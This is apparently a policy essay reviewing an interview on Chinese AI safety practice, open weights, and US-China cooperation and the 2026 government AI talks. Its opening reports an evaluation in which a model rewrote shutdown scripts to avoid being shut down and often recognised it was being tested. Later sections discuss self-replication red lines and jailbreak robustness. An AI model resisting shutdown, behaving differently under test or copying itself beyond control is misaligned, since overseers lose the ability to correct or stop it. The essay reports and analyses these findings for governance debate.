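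Other results were worse. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails. The model also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down, in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia urged caution about the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

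DeepSeek commissioned this study for a fee agreed in advance, so at least some of Concordia's money comes from a company it evaluates. According to Concordia, DeepSeek had no say in the tests or findings, and the fee did not depend on the results. The results suggest that this is true, since few companies would choose to pay for headlines about their model resisting shutdown. DeepSeek's request for an outside test also supports Tse's claim, given what Amodei had said about the company less than two years earlier.

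### What Labenz found in China

Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and spoke with researchers, company leaders and ordinary residents. He already sympathized with Tse's view, doesn't speak Chinese and named none of the people he met, so listeners can't check most of what he heard. But he opened with his finding that Chinese models had weaker safeguards against misuse than American ones, even though this hurt his own case.

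He thought OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for most of the difference. Without them, he said, the American lead would be "pretty slim". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, whose group tests how easy models are to jailbreak, had told him that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier, and Chinese models were easier still.

This comparison is a fair correction to anyone who thinks American companies in general are careful. It is less reassuring about risk because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models in the world and whose safeguards therefore matter most.

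Labenz also used a standard that Chinese researchers had set for themselves. In 2024, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed that safety and capability should rise together, along a 45-degree line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the latest edition of the evaluation that Concordia's staff contributed to, follows this idea. Labenz found that on Concordia's chart, closed models, mostly American, sat on or above the line, while open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tended to fall below it. A year earlier, Concordia had found the two groups about equal except in biology. The gap may have widened since, although the two versions of the platform cover different models and risks.

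Published safety tests also vary a lot between companies. Labenz cited Concordia's finding that five of ten major Chinese developers had recently published safety evaluations with a model, though not with every release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives a much less favorable count from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of those 31 had results by launch. The two counts can both be right, because a company that publishes results for one flagship but not for dozens of smaller models would still be among Concordia's five while lowering SemiAnalysis's percentage. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

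Both Chinese and Western AI companies have left questions about safety unanswered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of nine companies did not answer a safety survey from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The four were Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, xAI from the US, and Mistral from France.

Labenz had the impression that large, established companies took safety more seriously than start-ups, perhaps because they had more to lose. Senior staff at one large company insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, and said they had an AI agent that read American safety debates and reported to them every day. The start-ups were mostly trying to catch up. Labenz understood them to reason that American companies had released models of similar ability months earlier and nothing terrible had happened,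 so another such model was unlikely to do much harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own servers, where they can monitor and ban users. A year without serious incidents under those conditions doesn't prove that the same abilities are safe in a model that anyone can download and alter.

Labenz also criticized the Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks but never did. He called this "clearly bad", though he noted that Anthropic had since dropped many of the firm commitments in its own policy. His best guess was that Chinese companies see safety standards as the government's job, and that publishing their own might even look disrespectful.

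If he is right, companies that wait for the government to set the standard can follow every binding rule without ever testing for the worst dangers.

That autumn, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi.

### Open weights and harm abroad

Tse strongly favours open weights, which he thinks bring "tremendous benefits" for safety and innovation. He acknowledged the risk of misuse and listed possible remedies, though he said many of them might not work: removing hazardous knowledge from training data, building safeguards that are hard to strip out, writing licences that forbid harmful uses, and monitoring the platforms that host models.

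Labenz heard a different defence in China. Regulators there mostly deal with services, meaning the apps and websites people use, and pay less attention to the underlying models. Several people told him that the newest models have trillions of parameters and need powerful hardware, so a disturbed person can't run one on a laptop. Most users will therefore reach these models through a business that the authorities can regulate.

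He thought Americans dismissed this point too quickly. It is a good point about lone individuals, but it is much less reassuring about a criminal group or a hostile government, since either could rent or buy the hardware.

He also heard that officials believe they could withdraw a dangerous model after its release. They could order cloud companies to stop running it and remove it from the Chinese internet, and Labenz thought they might find people running it illegally through their electricity use. But hardly any other government could do this, so the release couldn't be reversed outside China. Labenz thought Chinese officials gave too little weight to the harm such a model could do abroad, including biological harm that could spread back to China.

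It is unclear whether Chinese companies will keep releasing the weights of their best models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue. Xi praised "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, but *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter issue on the speech, describes this as a broad slogan about sharing technology, not a promise about frontier models. Alibaba had already kept one version of Qwen closed. China introduced new export controls on AI that autumn, though Concordia AI did not think they meant the end of open weights. If China's best models become closed, outsiders will find them harder to misuse or inspect.

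## The claim that China and the West can work together on AI safety

Tse has argued since 2019 that China and the West can compete over AI and still reduce its dangers together. At first he looked mostly to researchers and companies to do this, but by 2025 he was asking for agreements that only governments could make. Part of his case for cooperation is that open Chinese models give Americans a reason to trust China.

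### From shared workshops to red lines

In 2019, Tse sorted the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and racing. To prevent accidents, he wanted Chinese and Western researchers to attend the same safety workshops, and laboratories to test their systems against common benchmarks. To limit misuse, he proposed shared norms on when a laboratory should hold back research or a model. He pointed to FIRST, an international body through which computer security teams warn each other of attacks. By his count, it had ten American and eight Chinese members.

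Tse's example of racing was a 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He said the car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brakes because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make Uber look worse than its competitors.

His most ambitious suggestion was that other leading laboratories adopt the OpenAI Charter's pledge to help a rival that was close to AGI. This seems unlikely to work between China and the United States, because the trailing laboratory would have to accept that its rival was careful enough, and its government would have to let it help a foreign competitor.

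In The Diplomat in 2024, Tse and his two co-authors wanted governments to agree on joint measures against frontier risks, compare their experience with rules such as licensing and outside audits, cooperate on technical safety research, and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. They also asked whether developers could agree on when to slow down or pause, but didn't suggest an answer.

Their most specific idea was that laboratories or governments should agree to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety and governance, a figure two dozen prominent academics had already backed. But a company could meet it partly by relabelling its spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so the company could count the cost as either safety or product development.

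Joint technical research also raises a political problem. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats technical cooperation as more likely than talks about red lines or risk management to help China build better AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is less worried. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But he concedes that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it.

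By 2025 Tse had moved towards the topics RAND considered less risky. On The Cognitive Revolution, he proposed red lines for advanced AI, continuous testing for early warning signs, and emergency protocols for when tests find them.

### A model that can copy itself

Tse said a red line should prohibit self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer and keeps running there without human help. The evaluation that accompanied the Shanghai AI Lab framework already tests for this ability.

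Governments would first have to decide what to ban. Tse wants limits on both models' capabilities and their behaviour. A behaviour ban would be easier to accept, but nobody would break it until a copy had already escaped. A capability ban would apply earlier but could rule out many useful models, since copying files and renting a server are ordinary tasks for a coding agent.

Testing should give some warning before a model reaches the line. The Shanghai framework sets "yellow lines" for this purpose, and crossing one triggers stronger safety measures. For self-replication, a model might cross a yellow line when it completes all but one of the steps in an isolated test. The developer would then share the result with other companies and governments, under a protocol agreed in advance. But it would have reasons to withhold the result, which would show competitors how capable the model was and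 might attract regulators.

If the next version completed every step, the emergency protocol would apply. For this, Tse suggested stronger security and mandatory human oversight. In practice, the developer might cut the model off from the internet and guard its weights more closely, while its government warned the other governments. None of this would help much if the developer had already published the weights.

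Tse did not say who would verify any of these steps. American testers could check many Chinese results by rerunning the tests on open-weight models. With a closed model, outsiders would have to rely on the developer or its government. The emergency response would be the hardest part to check, because outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has stopped using a model in-house. In 2019, Tse raised the similar question of how anyone could verify that a country hadn't used a particular AI technology. He called it an open question, and his 2025 plan doesn't answer it.

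An earlier agreement shows how much the wording matters. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support hacking of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A red line on self-replication would at least avoid that problem, since a tester can see whether a model copied itself without knowing anyone's intent.

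### Trust and secret work

Tse objected that the 2019 question about the Communist Party assumed government involvement was bad. He suggested that Tsinghua University could hold an AI safety conference with the government's backing. That is a sensible idea for a conference, but it doesn't show that anything can be done without the Party's support. If the Party can block any project, everything Tse proposes needs its approval, whether or not its involvement is good. This matters even more for his 2025 plan, which China's leaders would have to sign.

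Labenz relayed a sharper version in 2025. He said many current and former American officials might accept everything Tse had told him about China's domestic rules and still believe that nobody can trust the Party to refrain from "militarizing things" or racing to superintelligence. They would conclude that the United States must assume China will do both, and so must do both itself.

Tse replied that worries about secret development were "not grounded in the reality" of AI. Chinese companies release their best models openly. Private companies, not governments, build the most advanced models in both countries, and most of the few hundred top researchers know each other.

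These are decent reasons to doubt that China has a hidden superintelligence project. Such a project would need huge numbers of chips and many of the best researchers, and colleagues abroad would probably notice if those people stopped publishing. But Tse says little in his reply about military use, which Labenz had mentioned. An army can download an open model as easily as anyone else, and doesn't have to tell anyone how it uses it. Private ownership is also less reassuring in a country where, by Tse's account, the technology and policy worlds are closely connected.

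In 2019 Tse set aside "civil/military fusion", China's effort to share technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces, as a subject that deserved its own discussion. He didn't cover it in 2025 either, though he did discuss human control of nuclear weapons.

Labenz then returned to secrecy, saying that even if China releases many models, neither country can see what the other's government and a leading company might be doing in "some data center somewhere". He thought both sides were about equally worried and asked what could keep the situation stable. Tse criticised one existing proposal and then offered his three-part plan, but red lines and shared tests can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

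Sheehan answers the trust objection better by arguing that talks don't require trust. American officials can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they are testing for a risk, but over a long conversation they can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for its own reasons, and binding agreements are a bonus. Sheehan is asking for much less than Tse does, and he admits that it may not be enough. His approach also wouldn't show Americans what the Chinese army was doing.

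### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal Tse criticised came from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects. Every country would know this, so none would try to dominate the others in this way.

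Tse liked the premise that no superpower should dominate, but he had two objections. First, nuclear deterrence works because nobody can hide a missile launch, and AI has no trigger as easy to observe. He cited a graph from the research group METR, in which the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every seven months, and asked which point on it would count as the start of an intelligence explosion. Second, American talk of AGI by 2027 and American export controls might already look to Beijing like a bid for a monopoly.

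He also thought that a country adopting this policy would in effect be declaring that it was willing to go to war. Data centres are among a country's most valuable assets, and he feared a hair-trigger standoff over them.

Labenz agreed, so nobody in the interview defended the idea. Hendrycks and his co-authors present it partly as a description of the great powers' current situation. If they are right, those powers will be tempted to use sabotage even if people refuse to endorse it.

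Tse's complaint that mutual assured AI malfunction lacks a clear trigger also applies to his own plan. He wants a red line against AI that improves itself until people can no longer understand or control it, and that threshold is just as vague. But a mistake under his plan would do far less harm. A false alarm would lead to more tests and an awkward phone call, while under mutual assured AI malfunction it could lead to an attack on a data centre.

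### Export controls

Labenz asked whether people in China worry about secret American projects in the same way. Tse said there was less "fear and paranoia", but a good deal of resentment over American export controls on chips. He said the Chinese AI industry sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back and keep the United States dominant. He added that the controls also deny ordinary people useful services such as AI medical diagnosis. He thought that, from the Chinese perspective, they were perhaps one of the biggest obstacles to cooperation.

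He is probably right about the resentment. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker recalled that China at first gave the Biden administration's proposal for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. When the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who focused on the controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

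It doesn't follow that the United States should relax the controls, because the chips that run medical software can also train a dangerous model or serve an army. Tse didn't discuss this. McGuire takes nearly the opposite view to Tse's in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations.

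Sheehan is much keener on dialogue than McGuire, but he also opposes trading chips for promises about safety, because he thinks a country that does safety work as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. A Bloomberg column that Jewish World Review reprinted in September 2026 rejected such a trade too. If Chinese leaders really regard safety as a prerequisite for moving fast, as Tse argues, they have reason to pursue it whether or not they can buy American chips.

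### Unofficial dialogues

Tse has a lot of confidence in Track 2 dialogues. He told Labenz that they build trust and help experts work out proposals for their governments. His model is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Concordia has counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk.

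Tse sees Singapore as well suited to this work because it is neutral between the United States and China and many of their AI companies have offices there. Singapore has its own AI safety institute, and more than 100 experts contributed to a statement of research priorities from a conference there. Concordia also has an office in Singapore. But Singapore can only bring people together; it has no power to inspect American or Chinese laboratories.

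Labenz had just reviewed grant applications from AI safety charities, and he found it very hard to tell whether work on US-China relations achieved anything. Tse suggested two signs of success. The first was that a dialogue raised urgent topics nobody had been discussing. Concordia had recently run a dialogue on how AI could enable large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and he said the policymakers there were surprised that this could happen within a few years. The second was that participants could agree on a public statement, which shows others that agreement is possible.

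Both are signs that a meeting went well, but a group could achieve both every year without changing what any government or company does. A better test is whether officials later use the work. For example, a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

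Labenz also asked whether Tse felt like part of a minority in China, as Americans who work on cooperation often do at home. "I feel pretty mainstream," Tse said. He mentioned the many academics, companies and think tanks that favour international cooperation, and the effort Chinese conference organisers put into inviting and looking after foreign guests.

Chinese experts' writing from around the May 2026 summit supports Tse's claim better than hospitality, which is weak evidence. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" but wanted technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thought red lines on AI in nuclear command were essential because a total ban was unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges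 on model evaluation and incident reporting, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone.

Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, also found that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. So Tse's views seem mainstream among Chinese academics and think tanks, as long as cooperation means talks between equals. The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark in September 2026 suggests that Beijing is less open to cooperation to slow AI down.

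### The government talks of 2026

In August 2025, Tse complained that the official talks had lapsed. In a passage that Concordia AI reprinted, he also doubted that the Trump administration would "pick up the baton". That autumn, according to Concordia AI, Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.

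The new models seem to have mattered more than any argument about Chinese attitudes. Before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of attacks on American banks. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, complained that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of it.

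Chinese and American teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of China's "AI". Lee pointed out that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

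An incident channel could be used for cases like a near miss reported that spring. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the first analyst's report and had the operation called off. The commentary suggests that the near miss led to the channel, but its only evidence is that the dates are close.

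According to the same commentary, the channel was still only a concept in late September, and the two sides disagreed about who would decide what counts as a serious threat. The US trade representative had also kept chip export controls off the agenda, which suggests that the controls make talks harder but don't prevent them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His fuller remarks, quoted in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), were less clear. He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of not letting AI be autonomous in "major military actions", which would leave room for autonomy in smaller ones. Udinmwen's *Trump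 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

These results resemble parts of Tse's 2025 plan. The Shenzhen understanding is similar to a red line, though it limits how armies use AI rather than what models can do. It also extends the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, and Tse had told Labenz that the idea behind that agreement could apply more widely. The incident channel could be the start of an emergency protocol. But the governments have announced nothing like the shared testing for early warning signs that Tse proposed,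 and without it they will mostly use the channel to discuss incidents that have already happened.
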